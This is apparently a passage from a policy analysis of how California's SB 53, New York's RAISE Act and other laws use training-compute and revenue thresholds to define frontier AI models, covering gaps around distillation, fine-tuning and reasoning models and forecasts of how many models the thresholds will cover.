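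The sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could change the amount or count only spending on compute. A training-compute threshold could have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, its better successor. A spending threshold would have kept OpenAI covered throughout, because its spending on research compute was still rising.

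A company-based rule also removes the need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, which under a model-based law determines whether a developer has to publish another report. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a covered company should report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in any of its systems, and report separately before a decision that could raise the risk substantially.

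They raised two objections themselves. The first was that a company might split its research among subsidiaries to keep each one under $1 billion. But courts and regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one, and such a scheme would be conspicuous with so few companies at the frontier. The second, more serious objection was that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the leaders. They replied that the leaders would still need special oversight, but admitted that they did not have a very good answer for the other companies.

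The spending test addresses one of the working group's complaints about company measures, since it ignores a retailer's or a carmaker's other business. It doesn't address the complaint about DeepSeek, because a lab that develops a dangerous model cheaply stays outside the law until its budget grows. The threshold is also high compared with the cost of a single model. Even Grok 4's training run cost less than half as much, although xAI's other research would probably have brought the company's total above the threshold.

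Ball and Ramakrishnan briefly considered a hybrid, in which training one model above 10^26 operations would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law. They thought it would still have some of the drawbacks of a compute threshold but could be a sensible intermediate step.

### SB 53 in July 2025

California's legislature was working on a hybrid of this kind at the same time. SB 53, by Senator Scott Wiener, was still a bill to protect whistleblowers when the Senate passed it on 28 May, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Wiener rewrote it after the working group reported. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed the new text, dated 8 July, for a hearing on 16 July.

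The bill then applied to a "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) with more than 10^26 operations. A large developer's duties covered all its foundation models, however small. It had to publish a safety protocol and, for each new foundation model it released, a report on the risks it had found. It could leave models that posed no material catastrophic risk out of the protocol, but it had to explain how it chose which to exclude.

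The bill dealt more directly than any other American bill with the problem that o1 had exposed. A company that had crossed the threshold once would still be covered if it made its next model smaller and had it reason for longer. The bill would still not have covered DeepSeek-R1 unless DeepSeek had trained a much larger model.

From 2027 the Attorney General could replace the definition by regulation with one based on capabilities or money instead of compute. The new definition could not cover developers that had few resources or were well behind the frontier, a limit much like the purpose clause that Arnold and Bernardo had recommended. If such developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law.

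At the July hearing Wiener agreed to add a revenue test, so that a company counted as a large developer only if it also had more than $100 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had used that figure in a transparency proposal a few days earlier. The committee presented the test as a response to the California Report's warning that compute works best as a first filter. But because a company had to meet both the compute and revenue conditions, the new test could only remove companies from the law's scope. It protected startups but did not extend the law to capable models that the training-compute threshold misses.

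### The September cuts

Wiener narrowed the bill again in amendments dated 5 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its second analysis that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted amendments. Anthropic supported it.

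| | Text of 8 July | After the July hearing | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company covered if it | Has trained a model above 10^26 | Also has revenue above $100 million | Has trained a model above 10^26, with the strictest duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Models covered | All its foundation models, with some exclusions | The same | Only models above 10^26 |
| Who can change the definition | Attorney General, from 2027 | Attorney General, from 2027 | Only the legislature, after a yearly report |
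| Outside audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |

Every "frontier developer" must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, with facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A "large frontier developer", with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments for each frontier model. The basic duties apply even to developers with little revenue, which the July compromise had exempted.

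For reasoning models, the bigger change was restricting the law to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI had probably passed that threshold with GPT-4.5, so the July text would have covered a successor like GPT-5 regardless of its training compute. The September text covers a successor only if it passes the threshold itself. A company may therefore have to write a full risk summary for an older, larger model but do nothing for a smaller one that outperforms it.

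The law includes capability thresholds, but only in the duties of companies it already covers. A large frontier developer must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does when a model reaches them. The company sets those thresholds itself. The law uses training compute to determine which models it covers and revenue to determine which companies have these duties. The state can then check a company's conduct against the rules that company has published. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047.

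### What counts towards 10^26

The final definition, as quoted by the California Department of Technology, covers a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Because integer operations are included, a developer cannot lower its count by switching to integer arithmetic.

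The law counts computation used for reinforcement learning, which Heim and Koessler had recommended leaving out when the choice made little difference. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and the same amount for reinforcement learning, roughly the ratio reported for Grok 4. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the law applies, whereas pre-training alone would reach only 60% of the 10^26 threshold. The rule made no difference for Grok 4, because half of its estimated 5 × 10^26 operations would have exceeded the threshold.

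Inference for users does not count, and the definition leaves several of Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions open. For example, it does not mention synthetic data, which the European Commission's guidelines address in detail. A Californian developer could reasonably argue that generating text is different from training on it.

### Fine-tuning someone else's model

A harder case arises when one company releases its model's weights and another company trains the model further. SB 53 classifies a model as a "frontier model" based on its whole training history, but a company as a "frontier developer" based on how much compute that company "has used, or intends to use" to train the model.

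In the table, Company B modifies either Meta's largest Llama 3 model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or an imaginary open model trained with 2 × 10^26. The last column applies the EU's threshold of one third of the original compute.

| Original training | B's further training | Total | Frontier model in California? | Is B a frontier developer? | New provider in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
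| 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^25 | No | No | No |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 | 2.05 × 10^26 | Yes | No | No |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.48 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, B spends about $100 million at 2024 prices and produces a frontier model that has no frontier developer, because Meta and B each used fewer than 10^26 operations. A single company that did all the work would be covered. In the third row, the original developer is covered, but only for its own version. B has no obligations for the modified version, even if it has trained away the model's safeguards, which takes very little compute.

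Someone could read the law differently, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, which include the original run. If that compute also counted toward B's total, the law would cover B in the second and third rows. It would also cover a student who fine-tuned the imaginary model for a few dollars, which the legislature can hardly have intended in a bill about the best-resourced companies. The law's reference to compute that the person has used also weighs against this reading.

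SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which decided whether the original developer or the modifier was responsible. SB 53 has no such rule. Its definition of releasing a model includes making it available for others to modify, so a large company that publishes its weights should arguably consider likely modifications in its risk assessment. But the company would do this once, before release, when it cannot know what a particular modifier will do.

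### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, when SB 53 was still a whistleblower bill. That version of the RAISE Act defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 operations and had a compute cost above $100 million, as in the final SB 1047. The bill text on the New York State Senate site also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million.

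At the prices used earlier, $5 million bought between 3.4 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 operations in 2024, which is about the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1 and below even the European threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos had suggested covering any model whose teacher exceeded the training-compute threshold, and New York came closer to this than any other state.

The clause covered less than it seems to, because the act's duties applied only to a "large developer". According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, this meant a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. A newcomer that distilled a leading model for $6 million would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause would mainly have covered the small models that leading companies distil from their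 own large ones, which is still useful because these are often the models they sell most widely.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill placed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

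New York's amendments repealed the original article and replaced it with California's definitions, almost word for word. They removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost condition and added the $500 million revenue threshold. With California's wording, New York also adopted its gap for companies that fine-tune someone else's model.

The two states still differ in how they enforce the rules. New York's amended text, published by the State Senate, gives a developer 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires large frontier developers to file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and cover that office's costs. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature first passed.

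New York's regulator also has more power than California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts its direct authority to make rules with California's reliance on recommendations to the legislature. This authority probably doesn't let it change the 10^26 threshold, since the number is in the statute. From 2028 the regulator will publish a yearly report that may recommend changes to the law, much as in California.

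### Illinois and Washington

Illinois adopted California's definition in SB 315, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Maldonado reports that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, uses the same language. If Congress passed it in that form, the federal law would cover the same models that the three states already cover.

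Maldonado thinks all of these definitions lack a strong technical basis. She cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 will by 2030, far more than the handful legislators had in mind. She wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and revise it regularly. But the revenue test weakens her complaint about burden, because a company below $500 million has to produce only the short reports, however many models it trains. The test doesn't affect her complaint about missed models, including distilled ones and those that depend on long reasoning.

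The executive branch has moved away from numerical thresholds. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group with its own plan for federal legislation, states in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, a developer cannot work out in advance whether the federal government will hold back its next model, as it can with whether California's law applies.

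### The review due in January 2027

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The committee's September analysis says the recommendations may go beyond compute and revenue to capability-based criteria. The department cannot make the changes itself, and it has little obvious background for the task, since it usually approves and oversees the state's own information technology projects.

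The arrangement follows much of Arnold and Bernardo's advice on procedure. It has a fixed timetable, a named body, public input and a stated purpose for each definition. It omits the power to act between legislative sessions, which the July text would have given the Attorney General and which the European Commission has.

The stated purpose may also push the threshold upward. The department is to make sure that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier of AI development. As leading companies train larger models, a threshold that follows them rises, and a model that becomes dangerous some way behind the leaders falls further below it. In a finding in the September text, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that smaller or less advanced developers may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation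 may then be necessary. The July text would have required the Attorney General to make a proposal in that case, but the provision on the department's review contains no such duty. The department is still free to recommend a definition of the frontier based on capabilities, which would avoid the problem.

The department collected comments through an online form with a field for each definition, and considered only those that arrived before 1 June 2026. Its notice allows it to publish responses with the senders' names. California's official page for tracking these reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists due dates from 2027 to 2030 and shows no report filed so far.

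Even if the department recommends a change in January 2027 and the legislature passes an ordinary bill that year, the new definition would not take effect until 1 January 2028, about 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. With the compute needed for a given result halving every nine months, a developer could by then match a model trained with 10^26 operations in September 2025 using about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the threshold.

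## Why did lawmakers mostly keep training compute?

California's legislators based SB 53 on a threshold of 10^26 operations, even though they passed it a year after o1, when critics had already published most of their objections to training-compute thresholds. There are two pieces of written evidence for their reasons. A committee's analysis of the final amendments mostly explains why the bill became narrower, and a list of factors sets out what a state department must weigh each year when it reviews the law's definitions. The rest of the explanation is inferred from what lawmakers did.

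### The reasons on record

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reasoned in September 2025 that progress in AI had come mostly from training models with more resources, so the frontier models of any period would generally be those that took the most computation to train. The committee also wrote that the bill drew on SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the report by Governor Newsom's working group.

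The committee's own examples fit this reason badly. Its list of modern frontier models included DeepSeek-R1, which would have needed nearly thirty times its training compute to count as a frontier model under the bill. The committee expected that developers might need less compute to build a dangerous model as training became more efficient, and wrote that compute alone might not remain the best proxy for catastrophic risk. It left the matter to the yearly review.

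The European Commission's stated reason was that the capabilities of models trained with more than 10^25 operations "are not yet well enough understood", as quoted in *Beyond FLOPs*, a critique by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath. This uncertainty is a good reason to examine the largest models first, but it doesn't justify overlooking smaller models that reason for longer.

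### What California's yearly review must weigh

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, lists the factors the Department of Technology must consider. One is how far a developer can tell, before it begins to train or deploy a model, whether the law will apply to it. The department should aim for earlier answers where possible. Early notice lets a company secure the model's weights during training. The words "or deploy" still leave some room for tests of the finished model, which a company could run between training and release.

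The department must also aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. These factors closely follow the working group's advice. A simple test keeps costs down for developers that turn out to be exempt, and outside verification prevents a company from quietly deciding that the law does not apply to it.

The department must consult academics, companies, open-source developers and other governments, and consider similar thresholds elsewhere. If a federal law or regulation on catastrophic risk defines the same terms, the department must align with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill written by Anthropic treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. If Congress enacted that figure, California's department might have to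 recommend cutting the state's threshold tenfold.

The list does not include how closely a definition tracks danger, which Arnold and Bernardo had asked the working group to add, along with resistance to evasion. The department can still take danger into account, because the definitions must reflect technological developments and the scientific literature. But most of the listed factors favour a measure that developers know early, that is easy to apply and check, or that other governments already use. Training compute has all of these advantages to some degree.

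### Five triggers compared

The table scores five possible triggers on these factors and on how well each one tracks what a model can do.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? | Used in other laws? | Tracks capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the planned size and data | Mostly, but laws differ on what counts | Partly, from cloud companies' records | Yes, in the EU, New York and Illinois | Loosely; GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5, very likely with less |
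| Inference compute | No, it depends on settings and users | No, the conversion varies by task | Partly; nobody logs all use of open models | No law in Ansari's comparison used it | Partly; gains level off, and totals reflect popularity |
| Benchmark score | Only as a forecast | Partly; attempts and token limits change it | Yes, by rerunning the test after release | Partly, when the EU designates a model | Well for general ability, less well for particular dangers |
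| Capability evaluation | No, testers need a model | No, it takes experts and time | Only with extensive access to the model | Partly, when the EU designates a model | Best, if testers try hard enough |
| Company revenue or spending | Yes, from last year's accounts | Revenue yes; AI spending needs accounting rules | Revenue often; AI spending rarely | Revenue in New York, as a second test | Revenue poorly (DeepSeek was small); spending better |

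Training compute is the only trigger that does not clearly fail in any column, though it is far from the best guide to capability. Capability evaluation is the best guide but does badly on most of the factors in California's list. A legislature that cared mainly about danger could reasonably weigh these columns differently.

Some of training compute's scores are generous, because it is hard to measure. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring it, and that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. Outsiders without access to company or cloud records have little evidence to estimate it from. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put Claude Opus 4 above 10^26 operations. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, the three models Epoch AI tracked above that line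 in May 2026 were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, and Claude Opus 4 was not among them.

Lawmakers have tried spending thresholds less than revenue thresholds. CSIS describes a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, that would cover a model if its developer spent more than $5 million on compute for it and more than $100 million on compute for all its models in the previous twelve months. CSIS thinks the bill was aimed at models like DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million. The bill was still at an early stage in mid-2026.

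### Explanations that lawmakers did not give

Lawmakers wrote the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 before OpenAI announced o1, so these rules could not have responded to it. This explains the original thresholds but not the three state laws that followed. Federal agencies also kept using compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a Treasury rule, in effect from January 2025, that bans certain investments in Chinese AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. In the same month, the Biden administration published an export rule with a threshold of 10^26.

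The evidence of industry pressure is more direct. The Assembly committee listed thirteen ways Senator Wiener had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", including the September cuts to its scope. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

Lobbying explains how few models and companies the law covers better than it explains the choice of compute, which some of the bill's opponents attacked. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn quote the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, calling the threshold "an arbitrary proxy for capability and risk". In a letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected that the revenue test would exempt small companies with powerful models, giving DeepSeek as their example, and asked for a risk-based framework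 for all frontier models. They also asked that original developers have no duties for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified, so they were not simply asking for a stricter law.

Copying among lawmakers explains the choice of number well. CSIS calls the executive order's threshold the reference point for most state bills and a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were writing their own rules at about the same time. New York and a Massachusetts bill use California's combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that an Arizona bill repeats the compute, cost and distillation criteria of New York's earlier version. Some people also worked on policy in more than one place. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, co-wrote the California Report and was vice-chair of a group drafting the EU's Code of Practice.

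The EU set its threshold ten times lower than the executive order's 10^26, so the order mainly influenced the EU's method. The order set its own figure temporarily, pending consultation and technical revision. President Trump revoked the order, but three states now have that figure in their laws. When every state uses the same definition, a company has to do only one calculation, and California's review factors make such alignment an official aim.

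Lawmakers probably left out the alternatives more because there was no agreed capability test than because of copying. The working group doubted there were enough trustworthy evaluations, and the European Commission had not settled its own tests when it published its guidelines in 2025. Wiener's September amendments also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

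California was still building the institutions for capability tests in November 2026. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also described two newly signed laws, one creating a framework for organisations that verify AI safety and the other a registry of AI auditors. A capability trigger enacted in 2025 would have had to rely on companies' own tests or on testers the state had not yet approved.

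*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy. A crude trigger is tolerable for that purpose, because wrongly covering a harmless model means some paperwork for its developer. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because the state then gets no evidence about it.

The remaining explanation is that the committee was right that the most capable models would still be those trained with the most compute. Ruiloba Portilla's data support this in part, because models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. But training compute has grown more slowly than the committee expected. It cited a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much training compute as models had used in 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* puts the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini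 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations. Grok 4, still the largest known training run in July 2026, used about ten times that.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, this prompted the White House to consider reviewing powerful models before release. CSIS lists three models above 10^26 operations, and Mythos is not among them. It may well belong there, since companies rarely publish their compute, but outsiders cannot confirm from these estimates that the threshold covered it.

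### Fixed thresholds cover more models every year

Critics who worry about missed models want thresholds to cover smaller models, but even a fixed threshold covers more models each year as developers buy more compute. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many.

Kumar and Manning began with the total compute available for AI. One forecast had it growing 3.4-fold a year, while historical data on training suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight:

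(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1-fold a year.

They assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to inference, experiments and other work. To divide the training compute among models of different sizes, they used the pattern in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training compute, and models in the next tenfold band used about 9%. They also assumed that the largest model of each year would take between 5% and 50% of that year's total. They ran the forecast 1,000 times with varying values and reported the range that contained 90% of the results.

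| | Models above 10^25, cumulative | Models above 10^26, cumulative | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| End of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| End of 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within its ranges, but they had fitted the model to data that included those years, which weakens the test. Their dataset also contains only notable models, so the medians are more likely to be too low, especially for models far behind the leaders. On the other hand, some of the models would never reach the European or American market.

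The forecast for 10^26 has so far been higher than the public count. CSIS counted three models as of May 2026, which matches the low end of the range forecast for the end of 2025. The range for the end of 2026 starts at twelve. The gap could be due to undisclosed training runs, or to companies building smaller models and improving them with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

A threshold set relative to the largest run would keep the regulator's workload steadier than a fixed one, but the table exaggerates the difference because its first two columns count all models to date and the last counts only one year's. The medians imply about 34 new models above 10^26 in 2028, compared with 15 near the largest run. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could fix the reference model for three months at a time, so that developers know the rule in advance. But GPT-4.5's training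 probably lasted between three and five and a half months, so a developer could start below the threshold and finish above it, or the reverse. Kumar and Manning add that a relative threshold makes less sense if the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute rather than a model's rank.

The growing count has become an argument against Anthropic's draft federal bill. In a post that 24/7 Wall St. republished in October 2026, the investor David Sacks wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Falling training costs support part of his concern. A run of 10^25 operations cost roughly $7 million to $15 million in 2024. If compute per dollar keeps doubling every 2.1 years, it will cost about $1.6 million to $3.4 million by the end of 2028, which many startups could afford. But 165 or 306 models would still be far from most of Silicon Valley, and a revenue test like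 California's could exempt small companies from the heaviest duties.

### What changed around the number

Lawmakers kept the numerical thresholds but changed which compute counts and which developers the laws affect. California and the EU now count much of the compute that developers use after pre-training, which widens their laws' reach. California and New York also use revenue tests, which narrow the reach of their laws. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described California's revenue test as a way to avoid over-burdening smaller startups.

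Lawmakers also provided for reviews of the compute thresholds, but California has weakened those reviews. The SB 1047 text in AGORA would have let a state agency change the thresholds itself, as the European Commission can, while SB 53 allows only recommendations.

### Was keeping it a mistake?

The best case against the lawmakers is that, even if compute is a good measure, they could have kept the threshold and still covered dangerous models below it. The AI Act does this by letting a regulator add such models. The July 2025 text of SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but also covered a company's smaller models and let the Attorney General replace the definition later. Wiener gave up both provisions, and the final law only encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold.

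The consequences of a threshold missing a model could also become more serious. The recommendations that Newsom's office published in November 2026 include power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to develop its own successors. A gap matters more in a law that determines which systems the state can shut down than in one about publishing reports. But the recommendations also call for baseline standards for all AI companies, which might close part of the gap.

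Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that no alternative could have replaced compute as the first test. Even Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who expect more efficient designs to make these thresholds obsolete, accept that the criteria must be clear and that a multi-part qualitative test would create too much uncertainty. They also warn that developers might stop training just below a threshold to avoid regulation. That warning is less persuasive for California, because a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations has little reason to accept a weaker model to avoid a short report.

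Keeping training compute can also be defended on political grounds. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed while more modest ones became law, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Even if SB 53 misses a model, that model is no less regulated than it would have been without the law.

The reply justifies using compute as the first test, but not dropping the July provisions. A law can cover all of a company's models once the company has trained a very large one, without using a benchmark, exchange rate or capability test. The company knows its status before it trains the next model, and an outsider can check that status as easily as under the final law. The political defence is harder to judge because nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed the July text.
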